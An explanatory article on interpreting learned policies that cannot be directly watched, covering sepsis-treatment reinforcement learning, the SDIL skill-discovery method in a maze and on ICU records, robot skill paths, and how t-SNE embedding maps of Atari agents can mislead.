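# Interpreting learned policies whose behaviour cannot be directly inspected

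## When can a learned policy not be understood by watching it?

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A computer can learn a policy from recorded examples or by trial and error, usually as a neural network, whose numerical weights nobody can read as instructions. Interpreting a learned policy means finding out what it does and why. Sometimes an observer can do this by watching the agent (the program or machine that acts on the policy), for example to see where it turns in a maze. Such direct inspection fails when the situations are long lists of measurements and the actions are drug doses or motor commands. Researchers then examine a proxy instead, which is a picture, a statistic or a simpler model that stands in for the behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from intensive care, where the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection,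 has become a standard test problem.

### How a computer learns a policy

A state, s, is the information the policy receives at one moment, such as a camera image or a patient's latest blood results. An action, a, is an option the policy has at that moment. The policy is written π(a|s), the probability of action a given state s. If π(left | this square) = 0.9, the agent turns left on about nine out of ten visits to that square. Running the policy produces a trajectory, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which might be one game or one patient's stay.

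In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward, a number that follows each action, instead of showing the computer the right action. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. Many algorithms estimate Q(s,a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and then prefer the action with the largest estimate. In a game, the agent can try an action, observe the result and revise the estimate. Where trials are risky or expensive, the algorithm must learn from a fixed set of old trajectories. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this setting as offline. The policy that produced those trajectories is the behaviour policy; in a hospital, it is the clinicians' practice. In both settings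 the designer chooses the reward and not the behaviour, so someone who knows the reward exactly may still not know what the policy will do.

Imitation learning needs no reward because it learns from trajectories recorded from a skilled demonstrator. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given their states, by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, notes two weaknesses. The demonstrations have to be good, and errors can compound, because one wrong action may lead to a state that the demonstrators never visited. For example, a network that learns to steer from a careful driver never sees how to get back onto the road.

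Either method can produce a policy with parts. A skill is a reusable part of a policy, selected by a hidden variable z, with its own action distribution π(a|s,z). One value of z might make a delivery robot follow corridors and another make it open doors. If the choice of skill depends only on the current state, the whole policy is a weighted average of its skills:

π(a|s) = Σ_z p(z|s) π(a|s,z)

The data has no labels for z. Training finds values of z that help predict the actions, and people have to work out afterwards what each value represents.

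### From a maze to an intensive care unit

In a simple maze, the state is a square and the action is a direction, so the whole policy fits on one page as a set of arrows. The arrow on each square points in the most probable direction and is fainter where the policy is less certain. A maze with a locked door needs at least two pages, one for the agent with the key and one for the agent without it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained policies on mazes and on hospital records in *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. They drew arrows of this kind for a maze but found the hospital skills "difficult to directly interpret".

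Sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Clinicians give intravenous fluids and, if those aren't enough, vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients who reach septic shock die in hospital, and the right balance between the two treatments is still disputed. A computer that could learn this balance from old patient records would be useful.

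The usual setup took shape in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) and became widely known in 2018 through the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues describe a typical version in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They took 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and summarised each patient every four hours using 47 features, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. Each action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative otherwise.

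Level 0 means no drug. Gottesman and colleagues placed the boundaries of the other four levels at the quartiles of the doses that physicians had prescribed, so the same level can mean different amounts in different datasets. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used fixed clinical boundaries instead. For a four-hour step they come to:

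| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg of body weight per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

The number of features per state varies between studies. Sun and Tang use 38, while *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), which applies the setup to language models, uses 20. The four-hour step varies less. Eleven of the thirteen earlier studies that Sun and Tang list used it, one of them alongside a one-hour step. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), call four hours "quite coarse"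 and defend it as an initial compromise between how much data exists and how fast patients change.

An average stay lasts about 13 steps. With 25 choices at each step, there are 25¹³, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸, possible treatment sequences. Checking a million of them every second would take about 47,000 years. The records of 19,275 patients can supply at most 19,275 examples. A given policy would produce only a small share of the possible sequences, so the count somewhat overstates the difficulty. The number of states is arguably a bigger obstacle. Even if each of the 47 features could only be "high" or "low", there would be 2⁴⁷, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, combinations, and the hospital's equivalent of the arrow map would need an entry for each.

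### Four obstacles to watching

The arrow map works because all the states fit on a page, "north" means the same thing on every square, the result of each move is visible immediately, and a failed run does no harm. Policies outside mazes can lack any of these advantages.

Watching a policy may not be enough to understand it when its states have too many variables to picture. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) includes a one-dimensional thermostat and a data centre among its motivating tasks. A single line on a graph can show the thermostat's whole policy, which turns the heating on below a certain temperature and off above it. A policy for cooling a data centre may depend on many temperatures and workloads at once, which is more than a graph can show. One remedy is to merge similar states until the list is short. The AI Clinician sorts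 patients into 750 groups, so its policy fits in a table of 750 rows. Such a table is easy to read, but Gottesman and colleagues found that its contents can depend heavily on chance in how the patients are grouped. They sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the grouping. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, the agreement fell to 14%.

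**The meaning of an action can depend on the state.** *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes work on a car-racing simulator in which each action sets the steering, acceleration, brake and gear. Turning the wheel to the left keeps the car on the track in a left-hand bend, but the same turn takes it off the track on a straight. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a log of steering angles that doesn't show the road, and even less from the average angle over a whole race.

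**Effects that come late or stay hidden.** Death from sepsis may follow days after the decisions that contributed to it. The bedside monitor gives quicker feedback, but it can mislead. Komorowski and colleagues point out that clinicians often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, even though the excess may harm the organs and reduce later survival. An observer who watched a policy do the same would see these measurements improve and approve of it. The record also omits part of the patient's condition, so Sun and Tang treat the true state as unobservable and have a network estimate it from the history of measurements and treatments.

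Some learned policies cannot be watched because there is nowhere safe to run them. A robot can practise in simulation, but a simulator never matches the world exactly, so behaviour that looks sound in simulation may fail on the factory floor. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this difference the "reality gap". According to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), many systems have no simulator, and building one can be extremely difficult. In medicine, researchers instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from records collected under a different policy.

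Some tasks present only some of these obstacles. A simulated walking robot receives joint angles and velocities that mean nothing to a spectator, but anyone can see whether it falls over. In Go, the board is fully visible, but the purpose of a move may become clear only much later. Sepsis treatment has all four problems, which makes it a hard test for any proxy and perhaps an unrepresentative one.

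### What, why and whether it is good

A proxy can help answer what the policy does, why it does it, and whether doing it is good. People easily confuse these questions, and answering one may not help answer the others.

Gottesman and colleagues give an example in which all three questions have answers. They applied a standard learning algorithm to the sepsis data and noticed that the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, those with very high SOFA scores (a scale of organ failure from 0 to 24). Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Since the records had no data on equally sick patients who went untreated, the algorithm rated the untried option above treatments with known bad results. The recommendation made little clinical sense. Counting recommended doses by severity is enough to reveal the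 pattern, but explaining it required knowledge of the data and the algorithm, and rejecting it required knowledge of medicine.

Asking why a policy made a choice can mean asking which inputs led to it, or what in the training made the policy respond to those inputs in that way. In a related experiment, Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy whose only decision was when to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube). It intubated noticeably more often than clinicians did. A ranking of its inputs would probably have pointed, correctly, to signs of severe illness without explaining the excess. The policy had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess disappeared.

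A policy can also score well for a bad reason. Gross trained a policy on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy reached the highest survival probability the benchmark allows by relying mainly on the doses the patient had already received and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. This does no harm inside the benchmark, but Gross worries that it could fail outside the training data, a risk that the survival probability does not show.

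Agreement with clinicians is a common measure, and it belongs to the "what" question even when researchers present it as a sign of quality. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy picks the clinician's action, on the grounds that nobody can test on live patients. That is useful to know, but a policy with a perfect score would have copied the clinicians' mistakes too. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) similarly argues that the standard metrics measure imitation and cannot detect whether a policy respects clinical principles.

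### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

People can tell what some policies do without a proxy. Saulières distinguishes intrinsic explanation, where people can interpret the model by itself, from post-hoc explanation, which comes after the agent has finished learning. A small decision tree is the usual example of an intrinsically interpretable model. It might give fluid level 3 if blood pressure is below one threshold and lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) is above another. If the hospital uses that tree to choose doses, staff can read the exact rule behind each dose from its branch.

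The same tree can also be used to explain another policy after the fact. If the hospital uses a neural network and somebody trains the tree to copy it, the tree is a surrogate policy. It describes the network's behaviour only in cases where the two choose the same action, and the share of such cases is the surrogate's fidelity. The tree looks the same in both uses, and Saulières's survey puts both under the heading "Interpretable Policy". The difference matters to a patient, because a surrogate can show a sensible rule in a case where the network does something else.

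Performance is one reason not to use readable models everywhere. Saulières describes an experiment with a Mario game in which researchers copied a neural network's policy into decision trees of different depths. The deeper trees played more like the network but were harder to read. Whether every task requires this trade-off is an open question, and it would be a mistake to assume that sepsis treatment does, because nobody can measure performance there directly.

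Readable inputs matter as much as a readable model. Sun and Tang's policies act on a list of numbers rather than directly on measurements such as blood pressure and lactate. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary at each time step, produces this list by compressing the patient's history, and the individual numbers have no medical meaning. A decision tree built on them would have short branches, but no clinician could check a condition such as "component 7 is above 0.3" against a patient.

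## How were learned skills interpreted in a maze and in intensive care?

Zhao and colleagues applied the same method, SDIL, to mazes, where they could watch each skill at work, and to sepsis records, where they had to rely on proxies. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much researchers lose when they cannot watch the skills.

### How SDIL finds skills

SDIL learns by imitation from two sets of demonstrations, a "clean" set that the designer trusts and a "noisy" set of unknown quality. Earlier methods for such mixtures gave each trajectory a single quality score. Zhao and colleagues instead assign each step to a skill and score the skills, because one run through a maze can contain both efficient stretches and pointless detours.

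A network called the skill encoder reads the current state together with the five previous states and actions. It compresses them into an embedding, z′, a list of numbers that represents the situation inside the network. SDIL also stores K prototype embeddings, z¹ to zᴷ, one for each skill, and picks among them according to their distance D from z′:

p(z = zᵏ) = [1/D(z′, zᵏ)] / Σᵢ [1/D(z′, zⁱ)]

With three prototypes at distances 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are about 57%, 29% and 14%. Another network, the skill-conditioned policy, takes the current state and the chosen prototype and gives the probability of each action, π(a|s,z).

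Training adjusts all these parts to make the recorded actions probable. That goal doesn't guarantee distinct skills, because every prototype could end up with the same average policy, or SDIL could use one prototype for everything. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards mutual information between the skill and the state-action pair:

I((s,a); z) = Σ p(s,a,z) log₂ [p(s,a,z) / (p(s,a) p(z))]

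(For continuous measurements, an integral replaces the sum.) Mutual information measures how much a state and action reveal about which skill was in use. With two equally common skills, it is 0 if they behave identically in the same situations and 1 bit if every state-action pair identifies the skill.

Nobody can compute this sum directly for dozens of measurements, so SDIL trains an extra network, T, to judge how well a skill fits a state-action pair. For each step, the algorithm finds a similar step, which uses skill z⁺, and a dissimilar one, which uses skill z⁻. The loss is

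L_mi = E[ sp(−T(s,a,z⁺)) + sp(T(s,a,z⁻)) ], where sp(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

and it is small when T rates z⁺ highly and z⁻ poorly. The full training loss is L_imi + λL_mi. L_imi measures how badly the policy predicts the recorded actions, and the weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the skills apart.

Two steps count as similar if their embeddings are close and their estimated quality is about the same. The quality estimate starts from how often each set of demonstrations uses a skill. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, a skill's preference score is

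(p_clean − p_noisy) / p_clean

SDIL multiplies this by how accurately the skill predicts actions, then rescales the result to between −1 and 1. A noisy step gets its score from the scores of the skills it is likely to use. Every clean step automatically gets a score of 1.

Training has two phases. In the discovery phase, SDIL learns skills from both sets. The encoder also receives the next state, which can help distinguish demonstrators who acted differently in similar situations. In the reuse phase, the encoder no longer receives the next state. SDIL learns to choose among its skills by imitating the clean set, then adjusts the skills themselves.

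### Eight skills in a maze

The FourRoom maze has four rooms, joined by gaps in the walls, and one target position. A trained agent supplied 2,000 clean demonstrations that reached the target and 2,000 noisy ones that ended somewhere else. To see what a skill did, Zhao and colleagues fixed z to that skill, ran the agent 50 times, and drew an arrow on each square in the direction that most runs took. A fainter arrow meant less agreement among the runs. They repeated this for eight skills and ranked them by how strongly they were preferred in the clean demonstrations.

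The arrows are easy to read. The top-ranked skill heads for the target from inside the target's room. The third-ranked skill goes through a gap between rooms in one direction. The second- and sixth-ranked skills cover the same region, but one leaves for the lower-right room while the other stays and heads for a particular spot. In a separate map, the researchers coloured the squares by the skill that SDIL selected on 50 demonstrations of each kind. Some skills appeared in both kinds of demonstration, and others in only one.

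This is good evidence, mainly because the researchers intervened on the skill by fixing z and saw what the agent did. A reader can also compare the arrows with the walls and the target. In the maze, SDIL earned an average reward of 33.5 over 1,000 runs, compared with 26.7 for behavioural cloning on the same mixed data and 28.3 for the best rival method.

The maps may make the skills look somewhat tidier than they are. Zhao and colleagues drew a move only when the fixed skill was also the one SDIL would most likely have chosen. Their finding that each skill belongs to a region therefore comes partly from how they drew the maps. What a skill does outside its usual region is unknown. This problem doesn't affect the contrast between the second and sixth skills, because both maps cover the same part of the maze.

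### The same method on sepsis records

For the hospital study, Zhao and colleagues used sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a successor to the MIMIC-III database. The clean set was 6,630 trajectories of patients who recovered, and the noisy set was 3,573 trajectories of patients who deteriorated or died. The clean set therefore makes up 65% of the data, although SDIL is meant for a small clean set and a large noisy one. As in the usual setup, each step covers four hours and there are 25 treatment classes. The state includes physiological measurements and the previous step's treatment.

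For intensive care, Zhao and colleagues counted how often SDIL selected each skill in the two groups of patients, since there is no floor plan on which to draw the skills as arrows. The distributions clearly differed, although SDIL often selected skill 3 in both groups. This suggests which skills are associated with recovery, but not what any of them does.

They then plotted the embeddings using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. Each point is the skill encoder's representation of one four-hour step, coloured by treatment class, and black stars mark the skill prototypes. They made one panel with the mutual-information weight λ at 0 and another with λ at 1, and concluded that the skills were more strongly linked to treatment in one of the panels.

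Zhao and colleagues evidently mean that steps with similar treatments cluster better when the mutual-information term is on, but their text is inconsistent. In one sentence they report a stronger link with treatment in the second panel, but in the next they write that similar treatments cluster better "compared to" that same panel. They also list the weights as "1 and 0 respectively", which would give the second panel λ = 0 and reverse the conclusion. The captions settle the matter, because they label the first panel λ = 0 and the second λ = 1. Zhao and colleagues judged the clustering by eye and give no measure of it for either panel.

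### What the clusters could mean

SDIL may have found distinct treatment strategies, such as one for early fluids and another for heavy vasopressor use. That is the natural reading of the plot, but several less interesting explanations would produce much the same picture.

One comes from the training itself. The mutual-information term rewards any link between the skill and the state-action pair, so a stronger link at λ = 1 mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. It doesn't even have to be a link with the action. Mutual information splits into two parts:

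I((s,a); z) = I(s; z) + I(a; z|s)

I(s; z) measures how well the skills sort situations, and I(a; z|s) measures how much the choice of skill affects the action in a given situation. Only I(a; z|s) corresponds to a difference in strategy. For example, SDIL could use one skill for all mildly ill patients and another for all severely ill patients, with both skills copying the average clinician. If the two groups were equally large, I(s; z) would be 1 bit, the maximum for two skills, and I(a; z|s) would be 0. The plot would still show two clusters in different colours because severely ill patients get more treatment, but swapping the skills would not change any patient's dose.

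The term seems useful for prediction. Zhao and colleagues found that with λ at 0, SDIL could not extract useful knowledge from the noisy demonstrations in either the maze or the hospital. Performance generally improved as λ rose to 1 and declined above 2. Pushing the skills apart therefore helps SDIL predict what clinicians do, which is a reason to take the skills seriously, though it doesn't tell us what they are.

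The severity explanation in the example is plausible, because the plot's caption notes that patients in higher treatment classes are generally sicker. Anything that sorts patients by severity will therefore also sort them roughly by colour. If the 25 classes come from the usual five-by-five grid of fluid and vasopressor levels, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, the colours have a further weakness, because a single scale can't keep the levels of both drugs in order. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they numbered the classes, but if the numbering ran through the vasopressor levels for each fluid level in turn, class 4 would mean no fluid and the most vasopressor, and class 5 would mean a little fluid and no vasopressor. These very different treatments would be next to each other on the colour scale.

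Earlier treatments could also produce the clusters. The encoder's input includes the previous five actions, and clinicians who are giving a high dose now may well have given one four hours ago. An encoder that only passed on the last dose would then group the steps by current treatment fairly well. Gross's sepsis policy, which relied on earlier doses, shows that networks do learn this kind of shortcut.

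The clustering by treatment may also have a more direct cause. In the discovery phase the encoder sees the next state, and each state includes the treatment from the step before, so the next state contains the current treatment, which the plot's colours represent. Zhao and colleagues point out that this causes no leak when SDIL predicts actions, since the encoder no longer sees the next state by then. But the plot may come from the version that does see it. They describe the plot's points only as output of "the skill encoding module", which exists in both versions, and they used the version that sees the next state for the maze's coloured map. If they did the same here, some clustering by treatment is to be expected. This wouldn't explain why the clusters improve when λ goes from 0 to 1, but the training term already explains that.

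### Recovery is not the same as good care

The paper's introduction describes clean medical records as carefully examined and effective, but its data appendix defines them by the patient's recovery. In the maze, a demonstration that misses the target has failed by definition. In a hospital, recovery depends on the patient's condition as well as the quality of treatment, so a mildly ill patient may recover despite mediocre care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. Recovery is still a practical label, because an expert review of 10,203 stays would be expensive and better care should lead to more recoveries on average.

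A skill's preference score can be misleading because of confounding: the severity of a patient's illness affects both the treatment they receive and whether they recover. Suppose that a high-dose vasopressor skill accounts for 5% of the steps of patients who recovered and 15% of the steps of those who didn't. Its preference score is (0.05 − 0.15)/0.05 = −2, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking. The score cannot show whether the skill is harmful or is just what doctors do for people who are close to death.

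The score also affects the policy, because in the last stage of training SDIL collects the lowest-scoring steps from the noisy set and lowers the probability of repeating their actions. The policy could therefore learn to avoid a treatment because very sick patients tend to receive it. Data from equally ill patients who got the same treatment and survived would counteract this, so the net effect is uncertain without a breakdown by severity. The effect is worth checking for because Gottesman and colleagues examined policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

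### How well the policy copies clinicians

On test trajectories of patients who recovered, SDIL's policy chose the same treatment class as the clinicians 49.4% of the time. Behavioural cloning trained on the clean set alone reached 43.7%, and random guessing among the 25 classes would reach 4%.

SDIL scored lower on macro F, at 22.3 out of 100, though still above the 16.7 for the same behavioural cloning. The F score for a class combines precision (how often the policy is right when it chooses that class) with recall (how many of the clinicians' uses of that class it finds). Macro F averages these scores equally over all classes, so a rare treatment counts as much as a common one. The gap between 49.4 and 22.3 suggests that SDIL does well on common treatments and badly on many rare ones, which may include the extreme doses, for which an explanation would matter most.

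These figures also limit what the plot can show about the policy. Zhao and colleagues describe the colours as "target actions", which in imitation learning normally means the actions in the records. If the policy disagrees with the records about half the time, about half the points may be coloured for a treatment that clinicians gave but the policy would not have chosen.

### Checks that would separate the explanations

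The most useful check in intensive care is a small version of the maze experiment. Researchers cannot run 50 treatments with a fixed skill, because recorded patients cannot respond to new treatment. But the skill-conditioned policy takes the state and the skill as separate inputs, so a researcher can keep a recorded state fixed, swap the skill, and see how the action probabilities change. This tests I(a; z|s) directly and puts nobody at risk. It makes most sense for states in which SDIL gives at least two skills a reasonable probability. In other states, the swap may create a combination that was absent from the training data, and the policy's output may mean little.

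Other explanations need other checks:

| Possible explanation of the clusters | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are different strategies | Swap the skill while keeping the patient's state fixed | The action probabilities change substantially |
| The skills sort patients by severity | Compare skills among patients with the same SOFA score | The link between skill and treatment mostly disappears |
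| The encoder passes on earlier doses | Plot only the steps at which the treatment changed | The points cluster by the old treatment rather than the new one |
| The encoder reads the current dose from the next state | Plot embeddings from an encoder that never saw the next state | The clusters become weaker |
| The clusters depend on chance in training | Retrain from several random starting points | Different skills appear each time |

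Zhao and colleagues had already done some of the work for these checks. They trained a variant of SDIL without the next state, and it predicted treatments almost as well, with 48.1% accuracy and a macro F of 20.7. Plotting this variant's embeddings would have removed the most direct leak with little extra work. They also repeated their prediction experiments from five random starting points, so they could have compared the skills across runs.

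None of these checks would show that a skill preferred by recovering patients is good for patients. A first step would be to recompute the preference scores within groups of patients with similarly severe illness and see whether the ranking holds.

### Robot skills as paths on the ground

Robotics researchers also use mutual information to find skills, usually without any demonstrations. The robot explores in simulation, and training rewards it for behaving recognisably differently under each value of z. Researchers often test this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Ant's state has too many variables to plot, but it moves over flat ground, so they draw its path from above and give each skill a colour.

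Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, introduced DADS, which maximises

I(s′; z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z)

Here s′ is the next state and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The skills should lead to many different next states overall, but the next state should be easy to predict once the skill is known. In plots of movement across the ground, repeated runs of a DADS skill stay closer together than runs of a skill from DIAYN, an earlier method that rewards only diversity. A higher-level controller could also steer Ant to a goal by switching between DADS skills, but it failed with DIAYN skills.

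The training partly explains why the paths are neat, as it does for the treatment clusters. For their main comparisons, Sharma and colleagues gave the network that predicts the next state only Ant's x and y coordinates, which they later plotted. But a path shows where the robot went, which is part of its behaviour, whereas a point on the hospital t-SNE plot shows only how a network represented a situation.

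What happens without such a restriction shows how little mutual information asks for. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that DIAYN and DADS then taught Ant to strike various poses on the spot. Slightly different joint angles are enough to give away the skill, and they are easier to learn than walking. Their own method, LSD, drops mutual information and maximises the average of

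(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z

where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states and φ is a learned function that converts a state into a short list of numbers. Because φ may not increase the distance between any two states, the robot can earn a large reward only by ending up in a state far from where it began. On the ground, the resulting paths spread out in almost every direction.

Those paths leave out most of the body's movement. Park and colleagues found that φ had almost no correlation with the angles of Ant's leg joints, which swing back and forth whichever way it walks. When they trained a version of LSD with 16 separate skills, five were ways of moving across the ground, six were rotations, three were poses and two were flips. A ground plot would show the first five clearly but little about the other eleven. It also can't distinguish two gaits that follow the same route. In *Versatile Skill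 Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022), the designer decides which differences the skills should capture. Measurements of the robot's base are enough to distinguish patterns of overall movement, while joint measurements help to distinguish gaits.

More recent work still plots paths for tasks that suit it. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues reward each skill for visiting states that other skills rarely visit, and prove that their objective stays within a constant of the mutual information between states and skills. They drew ten skills as coloured paths through a maze. DIAYN and DADS produced distinct paths that missed the far side, CIC produced tangled paths that covered the whole maze, and their own method produced paths that reached the far side and were easy to tell apart.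 The state in this maze is just the agent's position, so the paths leave out very little. For a walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm, whose states contain 24, 78 and 55 numbers, Xiao and colleagues instead compared the methods by how well the robots learned 12 later tasks. The scores measure how useful the skills are as a starting point, but don't show what each skill does.

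## What does a two-dimensional map of a policy's embeddings show?

Plotting a skill as a path only works if the agent moves through a space that people can picture. For a policy that chooses drug doses, researchers often draw a map of the network's embeddings instead, as Zhao and colleagues did for sepsis. These maps are good for suggesting which states belong together but much worse for showing how distinct the groups are, and they can hide the unusual states that matter most for safety.

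### How t-SNE draws a map

If a network represents each state by 512 numbers, every state is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A two-dimensional map plots these points on a flat page and tries to keep nearby points close together. The most popular method is t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*.

It starts by turning distances into probabilities. Imagine that each point i picks another point as its neighbour, and that its chance of picking j falls with distance along a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on i:

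p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between i and j, σ_i is the width of the curve, and the sum runs over all points except i. If σ_i is 1 and there are only two candidates, at distances 1 and 3 from i, the probability of picking the closer one is 98.2%.

The width of the curve, σ_i, differs from point to point. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have and is typically between 5 and 50. It is defined as 2^H, where H = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities for point i. If those probabilities were spread evenly over 30 other points, the perplexity would be 30. For each point, t-SNE searches for the σ_i that gives the chosen perplexity, so the curve is narrow where points are dense and wide where they are sparse. t-SNE then combines p(j|i) and p(i|j) into one number for each pair,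 p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.

The positions on the page get probabilities too. If D_ij is the distance between two points on the page, then

q_ij = (1 + D_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + D_kl²)⁻¹

This curve is a t-distribution, which falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to solve what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a page only three can, so a page has too little room for all the points that are moderately far from a given point. With this curve, t-SNE can place those points further away than they really are with little penalty, which opens up gaps between clusters.

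Finally, t-SNE moves the points around the page in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

t-SNE penalises separating true neighbours much more than putting distant points side by side. The search usually starts from random positions, so two runs can end in different arrangements. It often begins with a phase called early exaggeration, which strengthens the pull between neighbours and helps clusters form. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) explains that methods of this kind prioritise local structure and allow large distances to distort. The distance between two clusters on the map therefore means little, and the axes have no meaning.

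Principal component analysis (PCA) is older and simpler than t-SNE. It finds the directions in which the data varies most and plots the data along the first two. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), includes an early example, a 1960 plot of 48 turtle shells on which the females are larger than the males. PCA tends to keep distant points far apart, but separate clusters can overlap. UMAP is closer to t-SNE. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* by van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) explains that UMAP first builds a weighted graph linking each point to its neighbours, then arranges the graph on the page. The user chooses the number of neighbours instead of a perplexity.

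### What researchers saw in the Atari maps

These maps became well known in reinforcement learning through DQN, a DeepMind network that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. In 2015 its developers ran t-SNE on DQN's last hidden layer for Space Invaders and coloured each point by the total reward that DQN predicted. The predictions were high both for screens full of enemies and for nearly empty ones. The developers inferred that DQN had learned that clearing a screen brings a new one full of targets. They printed screenshots next to the map so readers could see which screens they meant.

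Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) turned this kind of map into a method in *Graying the black box*. They recorded 120,000 states per game, each with 512 numbers from DQN's last hidden layer, reduced these to 50 numbers with PCA, and ran t-SNE on the result. Their tool could colour the map by predicted reward, by time, or by features of the game such as the position of the ball. Users could click on a point to see the game screen at that moment, then use buttons to step forwards or backwards through the game.

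In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball gets above the wall and keeps breaking bricks from there. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the DQN agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished, then moved to clusters in which the ball bounced around near the top. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a two-stage plan. Another cluster came from a bug in the game that let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the agent predicted high rewards there, as it did for real tunnels.

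In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The map split mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had picked up a diver. The agent never visited the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers, although the game awards a bonus for six. It also sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. These findings are useful, but they may not have required a map. A count of the submarine's positions would also have shown the unvisited area.

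The screens make these interpretations believable, since anyone can look at a cluster from Breakout and see a half-dug tunnel. Clicking on a point in a sepsis map would bring up a list of 47 measurements, and a clinician who read a dozen such lists might still not know what they had in common. Even for games, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICML complained that the paper seemed to assume either that the coloured clusters had an intuitive meaning or that readers already knew this kind of plot.

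Zahavy and colleagues also tested their clusters without relying on visual inspection. They grouped the states automatically, using the t-SNE positions and the predicted rewards, and recorded how the agent moved between groups in 100 games. They then followed 60 other games, marking a game as soon as its moves between groups looked more like those of the worst games than those of the best. The unmarked games scored better than the average of all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The groups were therefore of some use in predicting how well a game would go, at least in Breakout and Seaquest.

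A map of this kind covers only one network, because the 300th number in one network's hidden layer doesn't correspond to the 300th number in another's. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) gets around this by running t-SNE on the contents of the game's memory, whose layout is the same for every agent. The resulting map shows where each agent goes in the game, but not how its network represents what it finds there.

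*RLInspect*, a more recent tool, also maps states rather than embeddings. Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024) built it to help developers find faults during training, and it uses PCA to plot the states that an agent visits. They tried it on Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and concluded from the plot that their agent had explored too little. They acknowledge that PCA has drawbacks and suggest t-SNE as an alternative, but t-SNE would probably be worse for finding rarely visited states.

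### One plot from very different data

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE plot can have widely separated clusters even when the clusters in the data are barely separate.

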